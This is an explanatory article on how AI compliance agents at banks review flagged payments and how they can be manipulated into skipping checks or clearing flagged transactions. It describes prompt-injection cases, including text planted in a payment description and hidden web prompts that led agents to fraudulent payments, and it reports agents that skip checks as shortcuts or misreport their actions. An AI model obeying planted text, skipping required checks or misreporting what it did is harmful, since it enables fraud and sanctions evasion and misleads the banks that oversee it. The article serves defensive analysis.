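# Manipulation of AI compliance agents into skipping checks or approving flagged transactions

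## How a compliance agent handles a flagged transaction

A compliance agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that carries out a financial firm's compliance checks by reading case material and calling software tools. Banks and payment firms have begun to give these agents work that compliance staff used to do by hand, such as verifying new customers' identities and investigating suspicious payments. The customers under review write some of what the agent reads, such as their company documents or the note attached to a payment. A dishonest customer benefits if the agent skips a check or clears a payment that a person should have reviewed. Whether the customer succeeds depends on the checks, how the agent runs them, and how much the firm lets it do on its own.

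### The checks behind an alert

Reviewing flagged transactions is part of anti-money laundering (AML), the laws and controls meant to detect and report the proceeds of crime. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) cites a United Nations estimate that criminals launder 2% to 5% of world output each year, or about $800 billion to $2 trillion.

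The process starts with KYC (know your customer), the duty to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what business it does. A company that wants an account gives the firm its certificate of incorporation, a register of its members and a declaration naming the people who ultimately own or control it. The firm also asks where the money comes from (the source of funds) and should check the answer against more reliable evidence than the customer's word. Timothy Loh's *Guidance on combating high-end money laundering*, a law firm's summary of guidance from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking supervisor, describes banks that relied too heavily on what customers told them.

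Once the account is open, a transaction monitoring system checks its payments against a set of rules. A typical rule marks cash deposits above 10,000 dollars, and criminals soon learned to split their money into deposits just below that amount. A payment or pattern of payments that triggers a rule is called a flagged transaction. The system opens a record for it, called an alert, which somebody must investigate and then close or escalate.

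Sanctions screening compares names and payment details with official lists of people and entities it is illegal to deal with. Names vary in spelling and transliteration, so the software returns near matches, and someone has to work out whether the customer is the person on the list or only shares a name. An adverse media check searches for news that links a customer to crime or other serious risk. Keyword searches are cheap but return many irrelevant results. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) gives the example of the word "arrested", which appears in fraud cases and in reports of a project's arrested development.

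If the firm still suspects a crime after investigating, it must send the authorities a suspicious activity report (SAR). The report is confidential, and the firm must not tip off its subject. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) states that US firms have 30 calendar days from first detecting the activity, or 60 if they cannot identify a subject. The report identifies the people involved, gives the dates and type of activity, and includes a narrative of what happened and how, which takes the most work.

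Before agents, human investigators did all of this work. Naik and colleagues describe them moving between spreadsheets, case management screens and outside research services, often for several hours per report. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, estimates that the final stages of preparing a suspicious activity report take between 25 and 315 minutes. Most alerts never reached those stages. Nie and colleagues put the false-positive rate of rule-based monitoring above 95%, which in this field normally refers to the share of alerts that lead nowhere. Human review also had flaws. Timothy Loh reports that bank staff in Hong Kong closed some alerts without sufficient justification.

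### What happens inside the agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop and lets it use tools.

The firm first writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives at the start of every case. It contains the firm's policy on which checks to run, what counts as high risk, and when to hand the case to a person. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, includes a KYC screener among the templates in its *Agents for financial services*, and skills.sh, a public directory of agent instructions, carries the text of the screener's steps. The rating step, *kyc-rules*, is a grid of risk factors. More layers of ownership raise the rating, as does a vague account of where the money came from. Any hit in sanctions or adverse media screening triggers escalation.

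The model then receives the case material. Its context, the running text from which it produces its next step, holds the system prompt, application documents, payment details and tool results together, so policy and evidence reach it through the same channel. To address this, the template's document-reading step, skills.sh's *kyc-doc-parse*, includes an instruction to treat whatever the applicant supplies as data to extract, however it is phrased. The instruction is sensible, but it is also just text in the context, and a planted passage can sometimes override it.

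When the model needs a fact it does not have, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request, for example to screen a name. Software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context. The model then makes another call or stops. Unless the surrounding program forces a particular call, the model runs the sanctions search only because the system prompt tells it to.

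The model also writes the finding that ends the loop, which gives a risk rating, the evidence, the reasons and a proposed outcome. It could therefore report a clean sanctions search when the screening service has no record of running one. Anthropic logs every tool call in the hosted version of its template, so a reviewer can check the finding against the log.

Language models are useful in compliance for exceptions that fixed rules don't cover. In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, Marco Argenti, chief information officer at Goldman Sachs, says that rules-based systems already handle most cases and that thousands of people work on the exceptions. For example, an identity document may be close to expiry, or a customer may own part of a company in which a spouse also holds a share, so the spouse needs a KYC check too. Goldman's agents handle these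 cases by reasoning rather than by following a fixed rule, making what Argenti calls "micro decisions within boundaries." In the second case, the agent decides whether a further check is due at all. If it wrongly decides that none is, the spouse is never checked, even though no one refused to run the check.

### How much authority firms give an agent

An agent with the least authority only collects documents, runs searches and presents the results to an investigator. With a little more authority, it also recommends an outcome and drafts the reasons, but a person decides. Anthropic's *Building AI agents in financial services* describes an agent that monitors transactions across several systems, drafts a revised risk recommendation and sends it to an analyst for approval. If an agent can close alerts itself, no person sees the cases it closes unless someone later pulls them for a sample. An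 agent that can release payments can send money out of the bank, and that money often cannot be recovered.

Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, begins a risk review by asking what untrusted content an agent takes in, then what actions it can take and on whose behalf. The guide puts the agent-specific risk near zero if an attacker could write none of that content. A compliance agent can't meet that condition because it has to read what applicants send. The firm can still limit the agent's authority, for example by letting it recommend decisions but not make them. This limit protects less than it appears to if the analyst reads only the agent's summary.

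Most firms so far seem cautious about giving AI agents autonomy. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports its fourth survey on the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays the Financial Times, 80% of responding firms had deployed AI agents and 2% gave them high autonomy. The 2% is only a rough guide to compliance work, because about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, they reported on themselves, and the figures cover finance in general. The survey also found that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of those outside systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances.

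Similarly, most banks in Hong Kong use AI somewhere in risk or compliance, but only some say that it supports decisions as well as streamlining the workflow, and fewer still use autonomous agents in core detection. These findings are from HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), as summarised by Rowena (2026) in *4 Ways Hong Kong Banks Fight Financial Crime Using AI*. For the immediate future, the report expects "supervised augmentation", with AI as a co-pilot to investigators. The HKMA is nonetheless pushing banks to go further. Its circular to all banks, *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime* (Chan, 2026), noted that those with significant operations in the city had already filed implementation plans, and announced a workshop on agents for the following day. Raymond Chan, the official who signed the circular, had also told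 a conference that AI applications no longer merely assist and sometimes make decisions, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026).

Some of the best-known results in this field come from systems other than agents. One global bank in the HKMA report, for example, used a model that scores transactions and passes the scores to analysts. The bank cut false positives by 60% and investigated cases about 50% faster. A compliance agent would take over after the model has scored the transaction.

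A few banks have talked about using actual agents. First National Bank of Omaha says that agents halve the time its staff need to research alerts for fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). Evident's *Agentic AI's generation gap* examines Bank of Singapore's agentic assistant, which prepares reports on the source of a client's wealth. The bank says the assistant cuts the time from ten days to one hour, but that figure comes through the software vendor SBS Software and so deserves some caution. The payments company FIS, quoted by its supplier Anthropic, promises an agent that will shrink investigations "from days to minutes", but has so far only announced it. A supervisor would want to know how often the agents clear the wrong alerts, and these figures measure only speed.

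### Two published designs

Vendors rarely publish details of how their systems work. Two research papers do describe systems in detail, one covering a single check and the other the report at the end of a case.

Chernakov and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, built an agent for adverse media checks on individuals. It works in five stages:

1. A search module sends the person's name to a web search service and takes the top ten results.
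2. A crawler fetches those pages and strips them down to their main text.
3. A document processor cuts the text into overlapping pieces and indexes them by meaning.
4. The language model answers three questions about each document, each on a scale from 0 to 1 and with a written justification. Is this document about the right person? How negative is the description? How risky is the activity it attributes to the person?
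5. A final call to the model reads all the scores and justifications and returns an overall index, also from 0 to 1, of how risky it would be to do business with this person.

The team tested three inexpensive models, all since superseded, on four groups of names. The "clean" names belonged to prolific computer scientists. The other three groups came from public databases of politically exposed persons (people who hold or have held prominent public office), people on regulators' watchlists, and people under US sanctions. The mean index was as follows.

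| Group of names | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean names | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Politically exposed | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
| Regulatory watchlists | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| US sanctions list | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

The scores at the two ends of the table are far apart, which the paper treats as evidence that the system can tell high risk from low. In the middle are people on regulatory watchlists, whose mean score never reaches 0.18 even though they have drawn fines, bans or investor warnings. At most 36% of them can have scored 0.5 or more, so a firm that set its cut-off at 0.5 would clear at least 64% of the group. The sanctioned names are also the easy case, since a web search will probably find the sanctions listing itself, and sanctions screening would catch the name anyway. An adverse media check is most useful for people who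 are on no list but have negative press coverage, and the test had no group chosen to represent them. The paper gives neither the number of names in each group nor the rate of missed cases. The system reads only English sources, gives a ten-year-old story the same weight as one from last week, and misses anything the search engine ranks too low. It is meant to support a human decision, not replace one.

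Co-Investigator AI, a system built by Naik and colleagues, drafts suspicious activity reports (SARs). The team first gave raw case data straight to general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models handled simple cases reasonably well, but in complicated ones they invented transactions and contacts, even when told to add nothing, and checking the drafts took up the time saved. The team then split the work among several components.

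A data layer turns the alert into structured summaries, and a privacy filter masks sensitive details before the data reaches any outside model. Conventional machine-learning models then rank the likely types of crime. A planning agent uses that ranking to choose among seven specialist agents, which look for signs such as bursts of payments, links to high-risk countries or unusual details in customers' messages. Another agent fetches news and sanctions data from outside sources. A writing agent combines the results into a draft. A separate verifier compares the amounts, dates and identities in the draft with the parsed case data and passes any discrepancy to an investigator. The investigator edits the text and makes the final decision.

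Six experienced investigators from one large fintech company rated the drafts from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency, and detection of odd locations scored 5. The paper converts these ratings into percentages and concludes that the drafts were 70% complete and saved around 61% of investigators' time. The ratings do not support those conclusions. The 61% is the average efficiency rating divided by 5, so even the lowest rating would count as a 20% saving, and the paper reports no timings. The ratings support only the conclusion that a small group of professionals found the drafts moderately useful.

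Neither team tested its system against somebody trying to fool it.

### A payment of 48,000 euros

In a hypothetical case, a furniture importer that opened its account three weeks ago orders a payment of 48,000 euros to a supplier it has never paid before. The combination of new customer, new payee and large sum triggers a monitoring rule, so the bank holds the payment and opens an alert.

The bank's policy names five required checks, which staff or software must complete before the money moves. They cover identity, ownership, sanctions, adverse media and source of funds. The policy also has two manual-review triggers, which are conditions that send the case to a person to decide instead of the agent. One applies when the amount is over a limit, here 25,000 euros, and the other when sanctions screening returns a near match. The agent may make recommendations, and it may close an alert if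 all five checks find no problems and neither trigger applies.

In an honest run, with truthful papers and an agent that follows its policy, the checks go like this.

| Required check | What the agent consults | Who wrote it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Certificate of incorporation, company register | The customer; the state registry | Details agree |
| Ownership | Ownership declaration, register of members | The customer | One owner, with matching identity papers |
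| Sanctions | Screening service, for the importer, its owner, the supplier and the supplier's director | Governments write the lists; the customer supplied the supplier's details | Near match on the supplier's director |
| Adverse media | Web search on the same names | News outlets, and anyone else with a website | Nothing relevant |
| Source of funds | Sales contract, statement from the importer's previous bank | The customer and its buyer; the other bank | Deposit matches the contract |

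The agent makes each tool call in turn and reads the result. To check the source of funds, it compares the contract with the bank statement and finds the same sum on the agreed date. The sanctions check is harder because the supplier's director has the same surname and first initial as a man on a sanctions list, and the file contains no date of birth. The agent writes in its finding that four checks are clean, that the sanctions check returned an unresolved near match, and that both triggers have fired. It recommends that the bank keep holding the payment and passes the case to an analyst. A careless agent might have dismissed the near match because the surname is common.

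The analyst opens the screening result itself and asks the supplier's bank for the director's date of birth. The director is 31, while the man on the list is 58 and has a different nationality. The analyst records why the match is false, closes the alert and releases the payment. Even if the screening service had found no match, the payment would have gone to the analyst because of its amount.

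## What counts as manipulating a compliance check

The 48,000-euro payment went out properly because every check ran on true data and a person resolved the near match. Either step can go wrong, sometimes by accident. A person manipulates a compliance check when they deliberately influence what the agent reads or relies on, without authority to waive the check, so that a required check or manual-review trigger fails to work. They might use a lie, a planted instruction, or a true document chosen to mislead.

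### Four ways the payment can go wrong

The simplest failure is a required check that never runs. Suppose the importer's application says that its previous bank has already verified the source of funds. The agent accepts this and reports that the source of funds is in order without opening the bank statement. The log of tool calls would show that the check was skipped.

Corrupted input is harder to spot because the check does run. If the supplier's papers give the wrong name for its director, the screening service searches for the wrong person and accurately reports no match. The log then shows a completed sanctions check with a clean result. Banks had this problem long before they had agents. According to *New York State Enforcement Spotlight*, a summary of the case by the law firm Constantine Cannon, staff at Deutsche Bank removed details that tied payments to sanctioned parties, so the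 filters had nothing to flag.

A manual-review trigger can fail to fire if someone has altered the score or field it depends on. If the bank's 25,000-euro trigger reads the amount the agent copied from an invoice instead of the amount in the payment order, an invoice for 4,800 euros keeps the case from the analyst even when the payment order exceeds the trigger. Risk scores can fail the same way. The adverse media index that Chernakov and colleagues built uses the ten pages a search engine ranks first, so anyone who could change those results might keep the index below a bank's cut-off.

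Finally, the bank can approve the payment while a flag is unresolved, before anyone has established whether the supplier's director is the man on the sanctions list. OFAC (2020), the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, described a similar case at American Express in 2015. Gerhard Wisser, who was on the US sanctions list, applied for a prepaid card through a bank outside the United States. The screening system found a possible match and declined him several times, but that bank kept trying until the system timed out, which triggered an automatic approval. The system also sent the application for manual review, where an analyst wrongly decided that Wisser was somebody else and put him on an "Accept List". He made 41 transactions worth about $35,000.

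One failure can cause another. A wrong name for the director produces no near match, so the near-match trigger doesn't fire either. The amount would still send the payment to an analyst, but the analyst would see a clean screening result and have little reason to doubt it.

### Failures that are not manipulation

OFAC attributed the Wisser case to human error and defects in the screening system, and did not accuse the other bank of trying to overload the system. At the payments company Payoneer, OFAC found that flagged payments went out automatically, without review, whenever a backlog built up. In both cases payments were approved with unresolved flags and without a known manipulator, so a bank that knows which control failed still has to find out why.

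An agent that breaks a rule may simply have made a mistake. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran four openly downloadable models through 3,120 simulated conversations with bank customers, some of them impatient but none dishonest. The agents broke the bank's rules in 287 conversations, often because they miscounted days, for example letting a customer cancel a loan after the 14-day window had closed. They were much better at following explicit rules about order, such as screening a payee before making a transfer, and never broke one in three set-ups where they were given the whole manual. The study simulated only one bank, but it suggests that when an agent with clear instructions skips a screening entirely, the bank should check what the agent had been reading.

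An agent that skips a check under an authorised exception is following policy rather than being manipulated. Huyut's simulated manual, for example, exempts transfers between a customer's own accounts from screening. A bank may also let a senior officer waive a step that the bank itself added, but not one the law requires. Rabobank's US subsidiary had a "Verified List" of customers that was official policy, and the Department of Justice still said it circumvented the bank's anti-money-laundering duties.

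Agents also take shortcuts on their own. An agent told to close cases quickly might read ten headlines and record the adverse media check as complete. The customer benefits without having done anything to cause this.

In classic evasion, the customer never has to deal with the agent. The importer could split its order into small payments that the monitoring system ignores, so no alert opens for the agent to read. US law treats this separately from interfering with a report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* lists three offences: causing a bank not to file a report, causing it to file one with a material omission or misstatement, and structuring transactions. The statute covers cash reports and certain records, so it would not apply to the importer's payment, but the distinction is useful here too.

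Two payments of 24,000 euros would be a closer case, because they might still open an alert and the agent would then read them. But both amounts are true and the trigger works as written, so this is still evasion. Better protection for the agent would make no difference, and the remedy is a rule that adds related payments together.

### Who can steer the agent

In the table below, the payee is the importer's furniture supplier, and the vendor is a company that supplies the bank with software or data.

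| Who | Motive | Channel | On the 48,000-euro payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Get the account opened or the money released | Application documents, answers to questions, chat | The importer says its last bank already verified the source of funds |
| Payee | Get paid | Invoices, payment notes, its own website | The supplier's papers give the wrong name for its director |
| Insider | A bribe, a sales target, loyalty to a client | Case notes, exception lists, the agent's instructions | An account manager writes that a colleague has cleared the near match |
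| Vendor, or someone who has broken into its systems | Theft, or a paying client | Screening results, registry data, software tools | The screening service returns "no match" for a listed person |
| Another agent | Usually none; it passes on what someone else gave it | Summaries, scores, recommendations | A document-reading agent reports one owner when the papers show two |

Customers can manipulate a compliance check through conversation alone. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four banking agents against simulated callers attempting fraud. Some callers claimed authority they did not have, while others made requests that met every condition except one. In the more difficult cases, a request looked valid unless the agent remembered what the caller had said earlier. For instance, a caller might admit that money belonged to a third party, then ask for an ordinary transfer between accounts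 in the same name. The agents safely handled between 49% and 65% of the 107 attacks, each tried once.

Blue41, a security company, describes how someone with no relationship to a European bank could influence the bank's AI assistant through the description attached to a transaction. Outsiders can also use web pages. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) records two campaigns in which hidden text on malicious sites led agents to make unauthorised payments.

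Insiders know which explanations their colleagues will accept. American Banker's *Lies, coaching at StanChart kept Iran cash moving, U.S. says* reports prosecutors' allegations that two Standard Chartered employees coached a client on hiding his Iranian connections and lied to compliance officials about rejected payments. An agent that trusts internal notes more than customer documents would make such deception easier for an insider, who would only have to write a note.

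*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security in commerce, distinguishes two attacks through vendors' tools. A tool can give the agent false data, or it can change the transaction after the agent has reasoned correctly. If a tool swaps the payee's account number after the checks, the bank sends a payment that its checks never examined, so for the bank this is a form of corrupted input. The survey also warns that if an agent stores notes for later use, a false note planted in one case can affect cases long afterward.

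Another agent can mislead a compliance agent without anyone intending it. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked four AI models to judge whether a trading agent's orders in a simulated market obeyed the rules. One model, Claude Fable, accepted more rule-breaking orders when it also saw the trading agent's reasons for them. An explicit instruction to check the order reduced the error. A compliance agent is in much the same position when it receives a colleague's recommendation along with the evidence.

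### Hard cases

Suppose the importer sends only genuine documents but leaves out an agreement that gives a second person control of the company. The ownership check runs and finds one owner. If the importer left the agreement out on purpose, this is manipulation by corrupted input, even though the importer told no lie and planted no instruction. The US statute on cash reports likewise covers material omissions as well as misstatements. If the importer carelessly forgot the agreement, the check would fail in the same way, but that would not be manipulation. The documents alone may not show whether the omission was deliberate.

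Suppose the bank's head of compliance waives a step that bank policy allows her to waive, but does so in a chat message that the agent cannot verify. Nobody has manipulated the check, because she had the authority. The agent should still refuse to act until it can confirm the waiver, because a forged message would have looked identical. If it goes ahead without confirmation, the bank should record both an authorised exception and a control failure.

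The importer might also have nothing to hide and just be in a hurry. It falsely tells the agent that another department has already screened the supplier, and the agent skips the sanctions check, which would have come back clean. This is still manipulation, because the importer had no right to waive the check and deliberately got the agent to skip it. The bank was lucky that the supplier was clean, and the next customer to try the same thing may be hiding something.

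If the agent reads planted text and ignores it, no check has failed, but the text is still an attempt at manipulation. The US statute would also cover such an attempt in its own field, because it applies to anyone who tries to cause a false or missing report. The bank should still keep the evidence, since a customer who tries to instruct its software has given it a reason to look harder at the account. It needs to establish who wrote the text, because an importer may pass on a supplier's invoice without knowing what is in it. It should also find out why the attempt failed. Unit21, which sells AI agents for risk and compliance work, says outside testers found a possible route for planted instructions into its agent, but that limits on the agent's tools contained the effect. It contrasts those limits with guardrails written into the prompt, which an attacker can bypass.

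### Judging by outcome or by procedure

A bank could judge the agent's work by whether the payment was lawful. Sanctions and anti-money-laundering laws exist to stop certain people from moving money, and a bank that completes all five checks and then pays a sanctioned man has not stopped him. Judging the outcome also discourages box-ticking and can expose a well-chosen omission that leaves every log entry looking normal.

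The bank seldom learns whether an alert it closed involved money laundering. By Nie and colleagues' figure for false positives, an agent that closed every alert without reading it would also appear to be right at least 95% of the time.

The alternative is to judge whether the agent took the required steps using true data. The bank can check this before the money moves. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two agents that file identical disputes over an unauthorised transaction. One tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation, as US rules require in that case, and the other doesn't. A test of the result alone would pass both agents.

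Pass rates on the two tests can differ widely. In that benchmark's banking tasks, agents reached the right result in 94% of runs but passed on both result and procedure in only 6%. The grading was strict, with one missed requirement failing a whole run, and it relied partly on a language model that disagreed with a human expert on about one run in eight. The tasks were customer service, not money-laundering checks. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found the same pattern in airline and retail work, where between 27% and 78% of an agent's apparent successes involved at least one violation, depending on the model and the task.

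A procedural test also has weaknesses. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs counts every violation equally, however minor, and misses the unwritten standards that experts apply. For example, an experienced analyst may sense that a furniture importer is paying too much for chairs, which no list of five checks would include. It is also much harder to test whether the data were true than whether a check ran. The bank can find a missing screening or a payment released too early in a log, but to find out that the director's name was wrong, it needs evidence from a source other than the customer and the payee.

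Compliance therefore needs to test both procedure and outcomes. The bank should decide whether the importer's payment may go out today by checking that the procedure was followed. It can use the outcomes it later learns about, from a police inquiry or a late sanctions match, to judge whether its five checks are the right ones and whether their data can be trusted. The bank should count a skipped sanctions check as a failure even if the payment turns out to be lawful. If the agent completed all five checks properly and the payment still turns out to be unlawful, the agent may have done nothing wrong, and the bank should change the checks.

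To judge whether the agent followed procedure, the bank also has to check its actions rather than its messages. In 26% of the violations in Huyut's experiment, the agent took an action and then told the customer it had not. In a typical case, it cancelled the loan and then told the customer that the deadline had passed, so a reviewer who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

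## Customer data and documents that mislead the agent

The importer and its supplier wrote most of what the agent reads about the 48,000-euro payment. They might plant text that the model treats as an instruction, or supply false information. A bank needs different defences against each, and the figures AI developers publish on how well their models resist manipulation cover only planted instructions.

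### Why the model has no firm boundary

Ordinary software can separate commands from data. When a bank's program looks up a customer in a database, it can send the command and the customer's name separately. The database then treats the name only as something to search for, whatever the customer typed.

A language model has no such separation, because policy and evidence share one context. Software turns that context into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model uses all of them to work out what to write next. Developers mark where the system prompt ends and a document begins, and they train the model to follow the prompt and analyse the document. But the markers are tokens too, and training makes the model very likely to behave this way but doesn't guarantee it. Blue41 warns banks that, as a result, a field that used to hold harmless text can carry instructions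 to the model.

Honest documents are full of instructions, so developers can't fix this by training the model to ignore anything that sounds like one. An invoice includes instructions to pay into a particular account by a particular date. A certificate may be marked as valid only with a recent extract from the company register, in which case a careful agent should look for the extract. So the model has to judge which requests to act on. A human analyst does this easily because they know who wrote the document and what that person is entitled to ask for. The model has to infer both from the text, which may have been written to mislead it.

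Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker plants text in material an AI system will read, and the system treats that text as an instruction. In a direct injection, the attacker instead types the text into the conversation.

### What outsiders can write

A compliance agent takes in outsiders' text through many fields, including some that look official.

| Field | Who can write in it | What the agent uses it for |
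|---|---|---|
| Names of people and companies | Customer, payee | Search terms for the sanctions and adverse media checks |
| Payment reference | Whoever sends the payment | The stated purpose of the payment |
| Invoices and contracts | Customer, payee | The amount, the goods and the source of funds |
| Company records | The company that files them | Owners and directors |
| Web pages | Anyone | News about the customer |
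| Emails and support messages | Customer, or someone posing as the customer | Explanations of unusual activity |

An extract from a state register looks authoritative, but registries often publish what a company filed without confirming it.

Copying text within the bank can also obscure who wrote it. If an account manager copies the importer's explanation of a deposit into the case notes, the agent finds the customer's words in a field that only staff can edit. Blue41 lists a bank's notes on its customers among the exposed fields, along with merchant details and uploaded documents. To judge how far to trust a passage, a bank has to record who first wrote it, because the system where it is stored may point to the wrong author.

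### Instructions and false evidence

False evidence is untrue or misleading material that contains no instruction, such as a forged invoice or the wrong name for a director. An agent that never obeyed anything written in a case file would be immune to planted instructions but just as vulnerable to false evidence, because it would still rely on the file for facts about the importer. A human analyst might well believe a good forgery too, but would probably call the fraud team after finding a sentence that told software to skip a check.

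Some text falls between the two, such as the importer's statement that its previous bank has already verified the source of funds. An agent might skip the check because of this statement, even though it gives no instruction. The agent should still run the check, because the bank's policy requires it whatever the importer states.

Many firms try to catch planted instructions with a filter that estimates whether each piece of text is meant to direct the model. The filter won't catch a wrong director's name in a supplier's documents, because the name looks as ordinary as the correct one. The error can only be found by checking the name against the real company. A stricter filter wouldn't help, and it would block more honest invoices, since those contain instructions too.

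### Unit21 and the missing news

In early 2026 Unit21 hired Doyensec, a security engineering firm, to test its whole platform, including its compliance agents. *Risk Decisions in the Era of AI* (Perelman, 2026) describes a flaw the testers found in the adverse media check.

The platform put a person's name from its records into a web search without removing characters that search engines treat as commands about which results to show. Doyensec created a record for a well-known person and made a small change to the name field. In its summary, the agent then reported no adverse media about that person and profiled somebody unrelated.

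The altered name acted as a command to the search engine rather than the model, so the model received and summarised pages about the wrong person. A filter for planted instructions would have found nothing in those pages. For the bank, this is corrupted input, like a false director's name, except that the harm came from the name's effect on the search.

Unit21 fixed the flaw by cleaning these fields before they reach the search engine. According to Perelman, Doyensec found a possible route in its prompt injection tests but no complete path from planted text to a harmful result. She credits the platform's design, in which ordinary code gathers the data and the model can't write its own database queries or decide how to structure a search. She argues that text in a name field therefore never becomes a query.

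The flaw Doyensec found is an exception to that argument. The name did become part of a query, and by Perelman's own description of the design, ordinary code put it there, not the model. Moving work out of the model blocks many planted instructions, but programmers still have to protect the code that takes over the work.

Perelman, Unit21's product marketing lead, is describing a product her company sells. Her account of the flaw is easy to believe because vendors have little reason to invent flaws in their own products. Her praise for the design deserves more caution, since testers can miss an attack path.

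The case also suggests a simple safeguard. The software could report "found no page about this person" separately from "found pages, none of them adverse", because a famous person with no press coverage is suspicious. This would help less with the furniture importer, because most small companies have never been in the news.

### Bunq and the two-cent transfer

Vissers and Van hamme (2026) disclosed in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* that the European bank in Blue41's account is Bunq, which has more than 20 million customers. Bunq's assistant answers customers' questions about their own money and isn't a compliance agent. Bunq (2025) describes it as a financial assistant and support agent for the bank's users.

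In a controlled demonstration, Blue41 sent a customer two cents with text planted in the payment's description. When the customer asked the assistant in the bank's app to show recent transactions, it fetched the payment and passed the description to the model. The assistant then showed the customer a fraudulent request to confirm their identity.

Bunq's existing filters missed the text because it looked like normal transaction data when examined alone. It became harmful only once the assistant combined it with other material and acted on it. So a filter can miss planted instructions as well as false evidence. Blue41 reports that Bunq has since fixed the weakness and that the two companies confirmed the fix together. Blue41 concludes that filters need monitoring alongside them, which also serves its business because it sells software that monitors how AI agents behave. The demonstration is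 stronger evidence that filters aren't enough than it is for any particular product.

A compliance agent that investigates a payment also has to read the payment's description, so the same kind of text could reach it. One remedy Blue41 recommends to banks is to leave a field out of the model's context unless the task needs it. This is harder for investigations, because a customer assistant can list recent payments without their descriptions, but an investigator needs to know what a payment was supposedly for. The bank could still have one program extract the stated purpose as a short category, such as "goods" or "loan", and give only that to the agent that decides the case. That agent would then lose details that might have looked suspicious.

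### How well current models resist

Developers usually measure a model's resistance to planted instructions by the share of attempts in which the model follows them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives some of the most detailed figures. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer version in November, so the figures describe a recent model but not the latest.

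The security company Gray Swan worked with AI developers and two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to build a benchmark from attacks made in public competitions. In the competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed, 464 people spent three weeks attacking 13 models across 41 scenarios. According to Gray Swan, they made more than 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648, or about 3%, succeeded. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user.

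For the benchmark, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models and replayed them in 37 scenarios, some of which involved unintended payments. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Most of Fable 5.1's failures came when it operated a computer through the screen. In scenarios where it called software tools, which is how most compliance agents work, the rate was 0.0%.

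Those results are encouraging, but the attackers in the benchmark can't adapt to the model they are attacking. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that published filters failed against attackers who adapted to them. Anthropic therefore also ran tests with attackers that learn. In the coding and computer-use tests below, an automated attacker trained on the same scenarios it was tested on and made 200 attempts at each. The browser test used attacks developed against an older model, with 10 attempts per scenario. The safeguards are filters that inspect incoming material, plus, in the browser test, a second system that can block the agent's actions.

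| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

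Anthropic describes the coding tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, since a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each attempt. When a request touches on cybersecurity, Anthropic's system may pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every success by the stronger coding attacker came through that older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This should only partly reassure a bank, because it buys the whole service, including any substitute model. It should ask its supplier which models may answer and test those too.

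Benchmark scores can also become outdated quickly. The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic's September figure for the same model was 4.8%, by which time the benchmark included 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios. Anthropic had also changed how it ran the test, so the newer attacks may explain only part of the rise.

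In OpenAI's results, models failed more often against indirect attacks, which use planted text, than against direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports GPT-5.6 Sol failure rates of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports October figures for GPT-6 Sol that imply rates of 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.87% for indirect ones.

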